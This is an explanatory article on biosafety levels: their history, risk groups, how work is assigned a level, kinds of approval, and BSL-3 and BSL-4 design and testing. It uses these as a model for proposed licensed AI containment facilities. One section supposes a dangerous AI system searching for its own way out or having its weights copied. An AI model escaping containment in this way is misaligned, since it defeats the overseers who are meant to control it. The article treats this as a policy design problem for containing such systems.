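# Biosafety-level accreditation as a model for tiered AI containment facilities

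## Biosafety levels and the idea of containment tiers for AI

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four graded sets of practices, equipment and building features for laboratory work with bacteria, viruses and other biological agents. BSL-1 is for organisms that rarely harm healthy adults. BSL-4 is for the few that can spread through the air, can kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. Some countries use the term containment level (CL) for much the same thing. High containment means BSL-3 and BSL-4, and maximum containment means BSL-4 alone.

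People often use the term "BSL accreditation" loosely. Strictly, accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent and impartial within a stated scope. Most BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories do not have it, and operate instead under a government's authorisation or on the basis of engineering tests. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the system. Biosafety is an obvious model for containing something dangerous in order to study it, and that may one day include artificial intelligence.

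### The four levels and their barriers

GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a comparison of national rules by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes the levels in terms close to these (the examples are standard ones):

| Level | Agents it suits | Example | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Lab coat, gloves, eye protection; work on an open bench |
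| BSL-2 | Moderate-risk agents that can cause disease through accidental inhalation, swallowing or skin exposure | HIV, hepatitis B virus | The same, plus a safety cabinet for any step that splashes or makes an aerosol |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | The tuberculosis bacterium | The same, but with all work in a safety cabinet, and sometimes a respirator |
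| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne spread and life-threatening disease, with no vaccine or treatment | Marburg virus | The same, plus an airtight laboratory, filtered exhaust air and, in many laboratories, a full-body suit |

BSL-3 differs from BSL-2 mainly in its protection against airborne infection. At BSL-2, the usual concern is that a worker will be infected through a needle stick, a splash in the eye or touching their mouth with a contaminated hand. From BSL-3 upwards, a worker might also be infected by breathing the organism in. A safety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that guards against this by using a fan to draw air away from the worker and a fine filter to trap the particles.

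A biosafety level (BSL) describes the laboratory, while a risk group, also numbered from 1 to 4, grades the pathogen. The two numbers need not match. According to the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual*, work with a Risk Group 3 organism does not automatically belong in a BSL-3 laboratory.

Containment relies on two sets of barriers. Primary barriers are those closest to the hazard, such as safety cabinets, sealed centrifuge cups or, where a cabinet is impractical, the worker's protective clothing. Secondary barriers are the building and its systems, including airlocks, controlled-access zones, ventilation and liquid waste treatment. If a flask breaks inside a cabinet, the cabinet should contain the spray, and the secondary barriers are needed only if it fails.

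*Safety by Design* (2015), a monograph from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), treats the secondary barriers, which are built into the facility itself, as the distinguishing feature of BSL-4. Walls, floors and ceilings have no unsealed openings, people enter and leave through change rooms and showers, and a separate air system keeps the pressure lower inside than outside so that any leak flows inward. Following an earlier GAO report, NIH also argues that losing one layer is serious even while the others hold. The absence of an escape is therefore rather weak evidence that a laboratory is in order, and NIH wants every layer checked separately and regularly. UNC ranks strict adherence to standard technique above equipment, as the most important element of containment.

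### Where the levels came from

Biosafety levels were developed because laboratory workers were catching the diseases they studied. Scientific journals had reported such cases since 1893, when a researcher accidentally injected himself with tetanus bacteria, but for half a century nobody counted them on any scale. In 1949 Sulkin and Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 1,342 infections from 69 pathogens, with 39 deaths.

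Later surveys raised the total, and by 1978 Pike and Sulkin had identified 4,079 infections and 168 deaths since 1930. This was an undercount, since many laboratories chose not to report. In more than 80% of the infections, nobody could identify an accident as the cause, a finding that UNC's *Biological Safety Manual* repeats. Inhaled aerosols probably explain many of these cases, because ordinary handling of a liquid culture releases droplets small enough to float across a room and lodge in the lungs.

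Arnold Wedum worked on that problem from 1944 to 1969 as director of safety at Fort Detrick, the centre of the US Army's biological weapons programme. Wedum and Hubert Kaempf guided the development of the first prototype of the Class III safety cabinet, a sealed box that the worker reaches into through attached gloves. *Global Safety and Health* (2025), a history of high-level laboratories, dates this work to the 1940s. Wedum's 1953 paper *Bacteriological Safety* set out classes of cabinet and other containment equipment. Much biosafety equipment therefore came from a weapons programme and existed well before anyone graded laboratories.

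The grading followed in 1965, when R. C. Allen and colleagues proposed two scales. One sorted pathogens into hazard classes from A (harmless to people and animals) to H (extremely pathogenic). The other sorted laboratories from class 1 (minimal containment) to class 3 (maximal). Studies with pathogens in classes E to G needed approval from a biohazard committee. The scheme already had the main idea of the modern one, which is to assess the organism first and then decide what kind of laboratory it needs. In 1969 the US Public Health Service published a simpler list with four classes of pathogens.

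Regulators next applied the method to hazards that had not yet hurt anyone. In 1974 the US National Cancer Institute set three containment levels for viruses that cause tumours in animals, in case they could do the same in people. Biologists had by then learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what they might make. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed that containment should be part of an experiment's design, and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

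NIH turned those principles into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. Britain issued its own guidelines that August. The two sets differed in their definitions and details, and in March 1977 specialists from the United States and six European countries met at Heathrow to seek agreement on physical containment.

The World Health Organization published its first laboratory biosafety manual in 1983. American laboratories already had a detailed safety monograph, which NIH had issued in 1978 to accompany its DNA guidelines. In 1984 NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the first edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), whose "biosafety levels" replaced the P numbers. BMBL is advisory, though laboratories across the United States base their own rules on it. The foreword to the current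 sixth edition states that it "is not intended to be a regulatory document", but acknowledges that some people may use it as one.

### Five kinds of approval, in one laboratory

If the American manual is only advice, a laboratory's claim to be "BSL-3" must rest on something else. Suppose, for example, that an American university builds a BSL-3 laboratory to study *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia and was among the ten most common causes of infection in Pike and Sulkin's surveys.

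Before anyone brings in a culture, engineers commission the building by checking that fans, ducts and alarms work as designed. This will not catch a bad design, because a building can match its drawings and still fail at containment. NIH also observes that most commissioning agents have no experience of laboratory work. So the university also needs verification, which tests whether the facility's systems perform as containment requires, such as whether air flows inward and the seals hold. NIH adds a review of written procedures, since a biosafety level consists of practices as well as physical features. The fifth edition of BMBL called for verification before a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory opens and at least once a year afterwards.

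In certification, an outside team compares the university's records and test results with a list of requirements and signs a statement that the laboratory meets them. NIH's definition includes written assurance from a third party, but its monograph treats "verification/certification" as one activity and makes a third party optional, to be used "when appropriate". NIH required certification of the BSL-3 laboratories that it funded, but as of 2015 no regulation determined who was competent to certify them. Garbuglia and colleagues find that there is no single harmonised international certification scheme for BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, so certificates from two countries may attest to different things.

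Accreditation is about competence. If the university's laboratory also tested blood samples for nearby hospitals, a national accreditation body could examine its staff and methods and recognise it as competent to run those tests. Doctors could then put more trust in the results, but the neighbours would learn nothing about whether the exhaust air was safe. Garbuglia and colleagues note that, in general, accreditation does not replace containment certification, and certification does not by itself demonstrate analytical competence.

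For containment, it may be more useful to accredit the firms that certify laboratories than the laboratories themselves, because otherwise a university has only the firm's word that it is competent. Some people have wanted to accredit laboratories directly, and the American Biological Safety Association was developing a programme to do so when NIH published its monograph, which describes accreditation as typically voluntary.

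None of this permits the university to hold any *F. tularensis*. The bacterium is a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins on a US list whose possession requires federal registration and inspection. The university therefore needs a licence, used here broadly to mean legal permission from a government to hold an agent or do a kind of work. It must submit a security plan, and the Department of Justice must run background checks on the staff who will have access. GAO contrasts the advisory BMBL with the select-agent regulations, which carry legal penalties.

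In the United States, federal registration depends on which organisms a laboratory handles, not on its biosafety level. According to NIH, only laboratories that handled select agents had to register with the federal government in 2015. An identical BSL-3 laboratory that studied only tuberculosis bacteria, which are not select agents, would not have had to register.

In an inspection, officials or others with authority visit the university to check whether it still does what it promised. Gottron and Shea (2009), in *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories*, reported that CDC announced its visits beforehand and inspected each facility it regulated at least once every three years. The licence gives inspectors leverage, because a laboratory that loses it cannot lawfully go on working with the agents it covers, whereas a laboratory that loses a voluntary accreditation can carry on.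 In 2007 CDC suspended the select-agent certificate of Texas A&M University, reportedly because the university had failed to report workers' exposures promptly and had let people come into contact with select agents without a security assessment.

### Licensed sites for prohibited AI

Suppose that governments prohibited general autonomous AI, meaning systems that can pursue goals across many kinds of task without a person directing each step. Research would still be needed to learn how to recognise an illegal system, how to stop one, and whether any design could ever be safe enough to allow. Governments might therefore license a few sites to continue studying the prohibited systems, as some treaty proposals envisage, and someone would have to set the criteria for which sites qualify.

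An AI containment facility would be a place built to study a dangerous AI system while keeping the system, its copies and its effects inside. Copies are a worry because a trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Effects include anything the system causes outside the building, through a network connection or through the people who work with it. An AI containment tier would be a grade of facility, based on how hazardous a system it is allowed to hold. Nobody has established such tiers as a standard, although the AI company Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels, that grade models and the safeguards around them.

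The history of recombinant DNA offers some encouragement, because NIH wrote graded rules in 1976 for a danger that nobody had observed. The organisms were unfamiliar, but the cabinets, airlocks and air systems had been used against ordinary infections for decades. The designers of an AI facility could borrow isolated networks and guarded buildings from computer security, but those defences were developed mainly to stop human intruders rather than to contain a system that searches for its own way out.

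A pathogen laboratory must go through five steps to start operating lawfully and to continue doing so, and the comparison with AI has to hold at each step. The order matters because a building can pass every inspection even if its specification was written for the wrong hazard.

1. Grade the hazard. Biologists look at the organism and at what the experimenter means to do with it. For AI, someone would have to decide which properties of a system count, and how to measure them before the system is inside.
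2. Specify the building. Each biosafety level comes with its own practices, equipment and barriers, and each AI tier would need a list just as concrete.
3. Test it. Engineers can measure air pressure and look for leaks. An AI facility would need tests that could fail in an equally plain way.
4. Authorise it. A state, or several states together, would have to grant permission for particular work at a particular site, and be able to withdraw it.
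5. Inspect it. Inspectors would need the right to enter, enough expertise to understand what they found there, and a penalty that the operator could not shrug off.

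## How work with a pathogen is assigned a biosafety level

American laboratories assign a biosafety level to a particular piece of work, such as growing a virus in cells, rather than to the pathogen alone. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* summarises the six steps that the current edition of BMBL, the American biosafety manual, recommends:

1. Identify the hazards of the organism, including its risk group.
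2. Identify the hazards of the procedure.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any additional precautions.
4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, a subject expert and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that the staff are proficient and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the assessment regularly, and change the precautions if necessary.

GAO counts a risk assessment before any project starts among the key components of American biosafety.

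### Grading the organism

An organism's risk group depends on how severe a disease it causes, how easily the disease spreads, and whether anyone can prevent or treat it. NIH defines the four groups roughly as follows:

| Risk group | Disease in people | Prevention or treatment | Risk to the worker | Risk to the community | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in healthy adults | Not needed | Little or none | Minimal | Baker's yeast |
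| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available | Moderate | Low | Measles virus |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available | High | Low to moderate | Yellow fever virus |
| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available | High | High | Nipah virus |

The criteria can conflict. Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, but it has an effective vaccine, and HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, puts it in Hazard Group 2 in the official classification, *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026). HSE defines Group 2 agents as unlikely to spread to the community, which is true of measles only where most people are immune.

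A risk group therefore depends partly on the state of medicine and on who has already had the disease. HSE puts seasonal influenza in Group 2 but the 1918 pandemic strain in Group 3, because people today have little immunity to it. In 2023, after new advice on vaccines, HSE moved three tick-borne viruses down from Group 4 to Group 3, although the viruses had not changed.

Countries can also put the same organism in different groups, partly because regulators consider whether a pathogen is endemic in their country. Bickell notes in *Behind the Biohazard Sign*, an article on biosafety practice, that some countries put the anthrax bacterium in Group 2 and others in Group 3.

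### From risk group to biosafety level

The risk group is only a starting point, because the danger to a worker also depends on what the worker does. HIV is in Risk Group 3, but a project's risk assessment may correctly conclude that BSL-2 is enough, according to *Risk Groups*, a page from ASPR, the US government's health preparedness office. The main extra protection of BSL-3 is against airborne infection, so it would add little for HIV, which does not spread through the air.

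The fifth edition of *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* ranks a procedure's potential to put the organism into the air as the most important operational risk factor in deciding whether work needs containment equipment and facility safeguards. Pipetting, centrifuging, blending and even opening a container can release droplets. Needles, infected animals and large volumes or high concentrations of the organism add other risks.

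To choose a level, a laboratory can look up the pathogen in BMBL's agent summary statements, short entries that describe an organism's hazards, how it has infected laboratory workers, and which precautions suit which kind of work. Many recommend more than one level, depending on the work. The biosafety association ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) gives the current advice on hantaviruses, which people catch from rodents. Laboratories should handle blood serum and tissue samples in a BSL-2 facility with BSL-3 practices, and grow the virus in cell culture at BSL-3. They should work with rodents that the virus infects chronically at ABSL-4, the equivalent of BSL-4 for animal work.

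An organism may need different biosafety levels for different procedures if its form changes between them. *Coccidioides*, the fungus that causes valley fever, grows as a mould in laboratory culture and produces spores, and inhaling a single spore can cause an infection. BMBL recommends BSL-3 practices for growing and handling the spores, but only BSL-2 for patients' specimens.

In British law, the hazard group determines the containment level by default, so Group 3 agents go to Containment Level 3. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists exceptions, most of which are agents such as HIV and rabies virus that do not normally infect people through the air. A laboratory may drop some of the physical containment for these agents if its risk assessment supports this, but HSE still expects the training and supervision of Containment Level 3.

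The two approaches can lead to different containment levels for the same virus. BMBL now recommends BSL-2 for West Nile virus, with a further risk assessment for very concentrated virus or procedures that make aerosols. HSE keeps the virus in Group 3 and does not list it as an exception. An experiment that needs only BSL-2 in the United States may therefore need Containment Level 3 in Britain.

### The same virus under four procedures

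The biosafety level for work with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, can depend heavily on the procedure, and official advice on it has changed quickly. The table compares CDC's *Interim Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for Handling and Processing Specimens* (2021) with its replacement, *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024).

| Procedure | Recommendation in June 2021 | Minimum since December 2024 |
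|---|---|---|
| Routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples | BSL-2 | BSL-2 |
| Concentrating virus from wastewater | BSL-2 laboratory with one-way airflow and BSL-3 precautions, including respirators | BSL-2 |
| Growing the virus in culture | BSL-3 | BSL-2 |
| Infecting animals | ABSL-3 | ABSL-2 |

The differences in the 2021 column come from how much live virus each procedure involves. A swab holds a limited quantity, and many diagnostic tests begin by inactivating it. Culturing deliberately multiplies the virus, so a spill or a leaking centrifuge tube could release far more. Wastewater testing is in between because the technician concentrates the virus in the sample but does not grow it.

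By the end of 2024 CDC had dropped these distinctions, at least for the minimum level. Britain moved the virus from Hazard Group 3 to Hazard Group 2 in March 2026. The most likely reason is that by then most people had some immunity from vaccination or infection, and doctors had treatments. CDC still tells research laboratories to consider further measures if they generate aerosols, genetically modify the virus or work with large volumes. It also warns them not to apply the new advice to other coronaviruses.

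### Review, staff and revision

The scientist who leads a project normally writes the risk assessment, and someone else then checks it. At the University of Alabama, for example, *Project Registration* says that the biosafety officer considers whether the risk group and biosafety level are right and whether the work needs additional practices. The officer also inspects the laboratory and its equipment, looks at the experience and training certificates of every researcher on the application, and decides what further review the project needs.

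The work may need review by the institutional biosafety committee, a panel made up largely of the institution's own scientists and safety staff. NIH's rules for research with recombinant DNA require at least two members from outside the institution. BMBL strongly recommends review for other work too, and a regulator or funder may require it. The arrangement's obvious weakness is that most of the people who choose and check the level work for the institution that wants the project to go ahead.

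Staff proficiency comes after the choice of level in BMBL's sequence, but it can alter the risk as much as equipment does. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments in which people pipetted a fluorescent tracer to make spills and splashes visible. Participants made between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 pipetting steps, and the rate varied with experience. BMBL makes laboratory directors or lead scientists responsible for making sure staff have mastered the necessary techniques, can recognise hazards and know what to do in an emergency.

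A laboratory should repeat the assessment whenever its procedures change. The general recommendations also change. The sixth edition of BMBL lowered West Nile virus to BSL-2 and raised most handling of samples contaminated with *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, to BSL-3. It also changed the recommendation for the central European form of tick-borne encephalitis virus to BSL-3, but only if the workers at risk have been vaccinated. Two laboratories with identical rooms might therefore need different levels for the same work if only one has vaccinated its staff.

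### Unknown and modified organisms

A hospital laboratory usually does not know what is in a blood sample before testing it. *Biological Risk Assessment and Biosafety Guidelines* (2012), part of a CDC supplement for diagnostic laboratories, therefore recommends BSL-2 practices for all clinical work. Hospitals could hardly run blood tests if every unidentified sample required BSL-4 containment.

The rules are stricter for someone who knows that an organism is new. In Britain, anyone who intends to work with it must assign it a provisional hazard group based on the available evidence. HSE forbids them to assume that it belongs in Group 1, and if they cannot decide between two groups, they should use the higher one. Any unclassified virus from a human starts in at least Group 2.

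BMBL assigns BSL-4, the highest level, to agents that are related to BSL-4 pathogens and whose risk of transmission is unknown. A chart from North Dakota State University, based on the fifth edition, includes close antigenic relatives, meaning organisms that look much the same to the immune system. These stay at BSL-4 until there are enough data to move them. The default level for an unfamiliar organism thus depends heavily on its nearest known relative. This kind of evidence may be less informative for grading new AI systems.

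HSE's list does not include genetically modified agents, although it covers many of the natural species they come from. A laboratory that believes a weakened strain poses less risk than the listed organism must classify the strain as though it were new. It must also get HSE's agreement that the risk assessment is adequate, unless HSE has already published guidance for that case. In the United States, laboratories under the NIH guidelines similarly need NIH's approval to work with some weakened poxviruses below BSL-2.

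There is good reason to make laboratories get permission before they move work to a lower level. ABSA International notes that KIM D27, a weakened strain of the plague bacterium, caused a fatal laboratory infection. The strain was harmless to most people because it acquired iron poorly. The researcher, who died in 2009, had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron, and investigators suspected that the excess iron had made up for the strain's defect. Risk groups describe the danger to a typical healthy adult, and HSE tells employers to consider pregnancy, existing illness and weakened immunity separately.

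### BSL-3 "enhanced"

Some work seems to need more containment than BSL-3 but less than BSL-4. Laboratories often call this intermediate containment "BSL-3 enhanced" or "BSL-3+", but neither term has an agreed definition. The additions to BSL-3 may include fine filters on the exhaust air, a shower on the way out or treatment of liquid waste. One laboratory may have all of these, and another only the filters.

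BMBL gives specific requirements for some viruses, mostly insect-borne, and has a table of those that need BSL-3 with filtered exhaust. For animal facilities, it leaves any enhancement to the risk assessment and to local, state or federal rules. An outsider can't tell from the label "BSL-3 enhanced" what a laboratory has added.

Institutions also adapt the requirements one level down. Vanderbilt University Medical Center uses "BSL-2+" for certain Risk Group 2 and 3 agents, including some work with HIV, that it allows at BSL-2 with stricter practices. Like the hantavirus advice, this sets requirements for the room separately from requirements for how people work in it. This raises the question of why laboratories need levels if they can combine parts of different ones.

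### The WHO's alternative

The fourth edition of the World Health Organization (WHO) *Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, published in 2020, largely dropped fixed levels. WHO objected that people had come to match risk groups to biosafety levels automatically, so that a Risk Group 3 organism required a BSL-3 laboratory whatever anyone did with it. The risk depends on the combination of the organism, the procedure and the competence of the staff. An expensive building does little to prevent poor technique from causing harm, and WHO wanted precautions that countries with less money could afford to maintain.

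Under the WHO method, a laboratory gathers information about the work and estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be. It decides which risks it has to reduce, selects measures to reduce them, and later reviews whether they are adequate. The measures come in three sets:

- **Core requirements** apply to every laboratory. They include good technique, trained staff, suitable protective clothing and safe handling of waste.
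- **Heightened control measures** are additions for work with a higher risk. The laboratory chooses those that address its particular hazards, so it might add a safety cabinet without rebuilding the ventilation.
- **Maximum containment measures** are for the most dangerous work, and resemble BSL-4.

WHO applied this scheme to the pandemic in *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)*. It advised diagnostic laboratories to follow the core requirements and add heightened measures based on a local risk assessment, and it gave separate advice for handling large amounts of live virus. But WHO told laboratories that BSL-2, as the third edition described it, remained appropriate until the new manual came out.

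That stopgap illustrates the main attraction of levels, their simplicity. In an emergency, thousands of laboratories can follow the instruction "use BSL-2" the same day. The WHO method requires more expertise. An experienced biosafety officer can work out which measures a procedure needs, but a laboratory without one may get the assessment wrong, and a fixed list would at least give it a sound minimum. The laboratories that most need a cheaper alternative to BSL-3 may also have the least expertise to design one.

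Levels are also easier to compare and inspect. A funder who reads that two laboratories are BSL-3 has a rough idea of what both contain, even if national requirements differ. The US Federal Select Agent Program lets laboratories draw on various guidelines when they write their biosafety plans, but it inspects the laboratories against nationally recognised standards. With a fixed list, an inspector can record that something is missing. If the only standard is the laboratory's own risk assessment, the inspector must judge whether that assessment was right, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for argument.

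In practice, the two approaches differ less than their terminology suggests. CDC describes "protocol-driven risk assessment" as the core principle of BMBL, and WHO's three sets of measures still form a scale. According to the National Academies' *Workshop Discussion*, one of BMBL's editors asked users before the latest revision whether the manual should remain "performance based", meaning that it specifies results and lets laboratories choose the methods, or become more prescriptive.

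A sensible compromise is probably to treat the level as the default and require written justification for anything less. Britain does roughly this with its Group 3 exceptions. The laboratory keeps some freedom to fit its precautions to the work, and an inspector still has a fixed standard to start from.

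## What BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories must have, and how they are tested

A laboratory has to build rooms suitable for the level its work needs and show that they contain what they should. In the United States, much of the detail is in BMBL. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Canadian Biosafety Standard* (2022) is easier to follow because it has a column for each containment level and gives numerical limits for several tests. Its Containment Levels 3 and 4 (CL3 and CL4) correspond broadly to BSL-3 and BSL-4. Canadian laboratories applying for a licence submit test results to show that they meet the standard.

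### Through a BSL-3 laboratory

Workers at a Canadian CL3 laboratory open the outer door with a card, code or fingerprint and enter an anteroom, a buffer between the corridor and the laboratory. It has a "clean" side, where they put on protective clothing, a "dirty" side, where they later take it off, and a walk-through shower in between. The laboratory must stop people from opening two of the entry doors at once, which would disturb the airflow, but at CL3 a sign and a written procedure are enough.

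Before going further, workers check a gauge or similar device that shows whether air is flowing inwards. The ventilation system produces this flow by removing more air than it supplies. If the exhaust fan removes 1,000 cubic metres an hour and the supply fan delivers 900, the other 100 must come in from the corridor through the gaps around the doors. Any organism in the laboratory's air would have to move against this flow to get out. Windows do not open, and builders seal the gaps around every pipe and cable through the walls.

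Inward airflow depends on fans and ducts, so CDC requires BSL-3 laboratories to have a ducted ventilation system if they import organisms that need BSL-3 containment under a CDC permit. An interlock, an automatic link between two pieces of equipment, shuts down or diverts the supply air if the exhaust stops.

Inside the laboratory, workers open containers of the organism in a safety cabinet. Of the three classes of cabinet, Classes II and III protect the worker, the sample and the environment, according to CDC's *BMBL 6 Appendix A*. A Class II cabinet has an open front that the worker reaches through, with a curtain of moving air across the opening. A Class III cabinet is fully sealed and has attached gloves.

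In Canada, the room's exhaust air passes through a high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter. In the United States, this filter and the exit shower may count as "BSL-3 enhanced" extras.

Solid waste usually leaves through an autoclave, a steam steriliser built into the wall with a door on each side, so staff can load it from inside the laboratory and unload it from outside. Laboratories at every level must decontaminate infectious liquids before they reach the sewer. A CL3 laboratory needs a central treatment system for its drains only if it handles certain animal pathogens that are foreign to Canada. Each drain has a deep trap, typically holding at least 125 millimetres of water, to keep laboratory air out of the pipes.

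On the way out, workers leave their protective clothing on the dirty side and pass through the shower area to the clean side. If the power fails, a generator or battery should keep the essential systems running. A laboratory without emergency power must fail safely, with its doors locked and its ventilation stopped, so that no air is pushed out.

### What BSL-4 adds

A BSL-4 laboratory is either a cabinet laboratory or a suit laboratory. In a cabinet laboratory, staff do all their work through the gloves of a line of sealed Class III cabinets. In a suit laboratory, they wear a sealed one-piece suit with its own air supply and can move around the room.

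CDC's *Inspection Checklist for BSL-4 Suit Laboratories* covers most of the route through a suit laboratory. Workers enter through an airlock with airtight doors, wearing suits supplied with filtered breathing air. The pressure is higher inside the suit than outside, so if the fabric tears, air blows out and the organism is less likely to get in. The room is at lower pressure than the corridor, so air tends to flow into the room rather than out of it. Breathing air comes from more than one compressor, and an emergency supply must last long enough for everyone in the laboratory to leave.

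Even in suits, staff must handle infectious material only in safety cabinets or other containment devices, never in open vessels on the bench, and CDC's inspectors check that they do. If a worker drops a flask inside a cabinet, the cabinet, the suit and the room act as successive barriers.

Leaving takes longer. The worker first stands in a chemical shower that disinfects the outside of the suit, because taking off a contaminated suit could expose the person inside it. The worker then takes the suit off in an inner changing room, has an ordinary shower and dresses in an outer changing room. If the chemical shower fails, the laboratory needs another way to disinfect the suit, such as a tank of disinfectant that drains by gravity.

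Many requirements for the building's systems are also stricter at BSL-4 than at BSL-3. The table gives the Canadian requirements for ordinary laboratory rooms and excludes rooms that house large animals.

| Feature | CL3 | CL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anteroom doors | Any suitable means of preventing two from opening at once | Mechanical or electronic interlocks, with airtight doors on the containment barrier |
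| Supply air | Protection against backflow where ducts are shared | HEPA filter |
| Exhaust air | One HEPA filter | Two HEPA filters in series |
| Maximum leakage from contaminated ducts at commissioning | 1% of their volume per minute | 0.1% of their volume per minute |
| Drains | Central treatment only for certain animal pathogens | Central treatment for all liquid waste |
| Backup power | Emergency power, or failure in a safe state | The same, plus uninterruptible power for life support, building controls and security |

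The filter on the incoming air keeps laboratory air from escaping through the supply duct if the flow reverses. A CL3 laboratory can instead use a damper, a flap that closes the duct when the ventilation fails. A filter works without having to receive a signal or move at the right moment, and the Public Health Agency of Canada considers it the only appropriate protection at CL4.

Designers duplicate the barriers mainly because there may be no vaccine or drug to rely on if containment fails.

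### The American verification policy

The Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture, specified the verification it expected at BSL-4 later than BMBL did. Its policy for BSL-3 took effect in August 2011. According to its slides, *Policy Statement for BSL-4 and ABSL-4 Laboratory Verification* (2023), the program published a draft policy for BSL-4 in January 2022 and the final version in February 2023. Federal testing policy was therefore more explicit for BSL-3 than for BSL-4 for more than eleven years.

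The underlying law requires containment to be "sufficient to contain the select agent or toxin". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2023) lists what a BSL-4 laboratory must do to show this. The laboratory must test its ventilation before it opens, every year, and after any major change or the repair of any major problem. The policy defines a year as 365 days, so a laboratory may not test in January of one year and December of the next, almost two years apart.

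Major changes include replacing or repairing a fan, altering the dampers or control system, moving a wall, and adding or removing a cabinet connected to the ducts. They also include changing the programming of the building automation system, the computer system that controls the ventilation and records air pressures. A change to the control logic can reverse the airflow, just as a broken fan can. Recurring ventilation failures and faulty alarms count as major problems.

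### Making the ventilation fail

A laboratory can have perfect airflow on an ordinary day and lose containment when a fan stops. The policy therefore requires staff to test three kinds of failure:

1. **A fan breaks down.** Staff stop a supply or exhaust fan, and the backup fan has to take over.
2. **The power goes out.** The laboratory has to switch automatically from normal power to its backup supply.
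3. **The power comes back.** The laboratory has to switch back to normal power.

The most obvious danger is that the exhaust stops while the supply continues. Suppose a room of 100 cubic metres receives 1,000 cubic metres of air an hour. If the exhaust stopped and no air could leak out, the pressure would at first rise by about 280 pascals every second. Neighbouring rooms in a laboratory usually differ by only tens of pascals, so the room could go from negative to positive pressure in well under a second. Laboratories need automatic interlocks because nobody could react that quickly.

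The return of normal power is tested separately because fans may slow down and restart at different rates. If the supply fan speeds up before the exhaust fan, the room can briefly be at higher pressure than the corridor, even though both fans work.

To pass, the laboratory must show that no airflow reversal that starts in the BSL-4 area crosses the containment boundary. A brief reversal between two rooms inside the boundary is therefore not an automatic failure. The laboratory can use pressure records from its building automation system as evidence for the switch to backup power. The policy does not specify how often the system must record pressure, and a system that records it once a minute could miss a five-second reversal.

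Canada requires similar failure tests, but only at commissioning, every ten years, and after relevant changes or at the regulator's request. Its criterion is also looser, because airflow at the laboratory's doors may reverse as long as the reversal is not "sustained". Canada is stricter about airtightness, requiring an annual test of CL4 laboratories with a numerical limit. The American policy mentions this test as one optional way to check the boundary and sets no limit.

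### Alarms, interlocks and decontamination

In addition to ventilation tests, the Federal Select Agent Program requires BSL-4 laboratories to recalibrate the instruments that monitor containment every year, because a gauge stuck at a normal reading would hide a failure. The annual work also includes checking every alarm, including those for airflow, breathing air, fire, security and backflow into the water supply. Staff must also test the quality of the main and backup breathing air, have the safety cabinets certified and replace any defective seals on centrifuges and other primary barriers.

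Laboratories must check interlocks and their manual overrides as part of routine maintenance. In the Canadian method for doors, a tester opens one door and tries to open the other, then repeats the test starting with the second door. The overrides need checking because someone may have to get out in an emergency.

Decontamination systems are harder to test, since a machine can reach its set temperature without killing everything inside. BSL-4 laboratories therefore have to validate their autoclaves and effluent systems biologically at least once a year. A common method is to put a strip of hardy bacterial spores in the load, run the cycle and see whether anything grows afterwards. In Canada, the validation load must represent what the laboratory actually processes, since a cycle that kills spores in an empty autoclave may not kill them in a tightly packed bag of waste. The agency recommends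 using non-infectious mock loads.

To test a chemical shower without exposing anyone to the pathogen, Canadian laboratories can put a known quantity of a substitute organism on different materials and measure how much survives. The substitute must be at least as resistant to the disinfectant as the pathogen in use.

### The shorter list for BSL-3

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2014) covers the same three kinds of ventilation failure at BSL-3, but requires the tests only before opening and after major changes or problems. A BSL-3 laboratory that has neither could go for decades without repeating them. The criteria are also easier to meet:

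- A laboratory without a backup fan can pass if the airflow simply stops, provided that none flows out. At BSL-4, a backup fan has to take over.
- The anteroom counts as part of the containment area, so air from the laboratory may enter it.
- If the pressure rises briefly and weakly, the laboratory can repeat the test with smoke, or with dry ice in water, at the base of the closed door. It passes if the vapour shows that no air is coming out.

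The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety FAQ’s* (2012) allowed laboratories to simulate a power failure by switching off the supply and exhaust fans together, because a real switch to the generator could disrupt the rest of the building and damage equipment. This tests how the air moves when the fans stop, but not whether the generator will start. The program also did not require a test in which every exhaust fan failed at once.

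BSL-3 laboratories have eleven annual checks, which include confirming that air flows inwards, looking for cracks, having cabinets certified and testing the emergency showers. Laboratories must have any exhaust HEPA filters certified. Staff must confirm that the airflow gauges match what they observe, but calibrating the gauges is only recommended.

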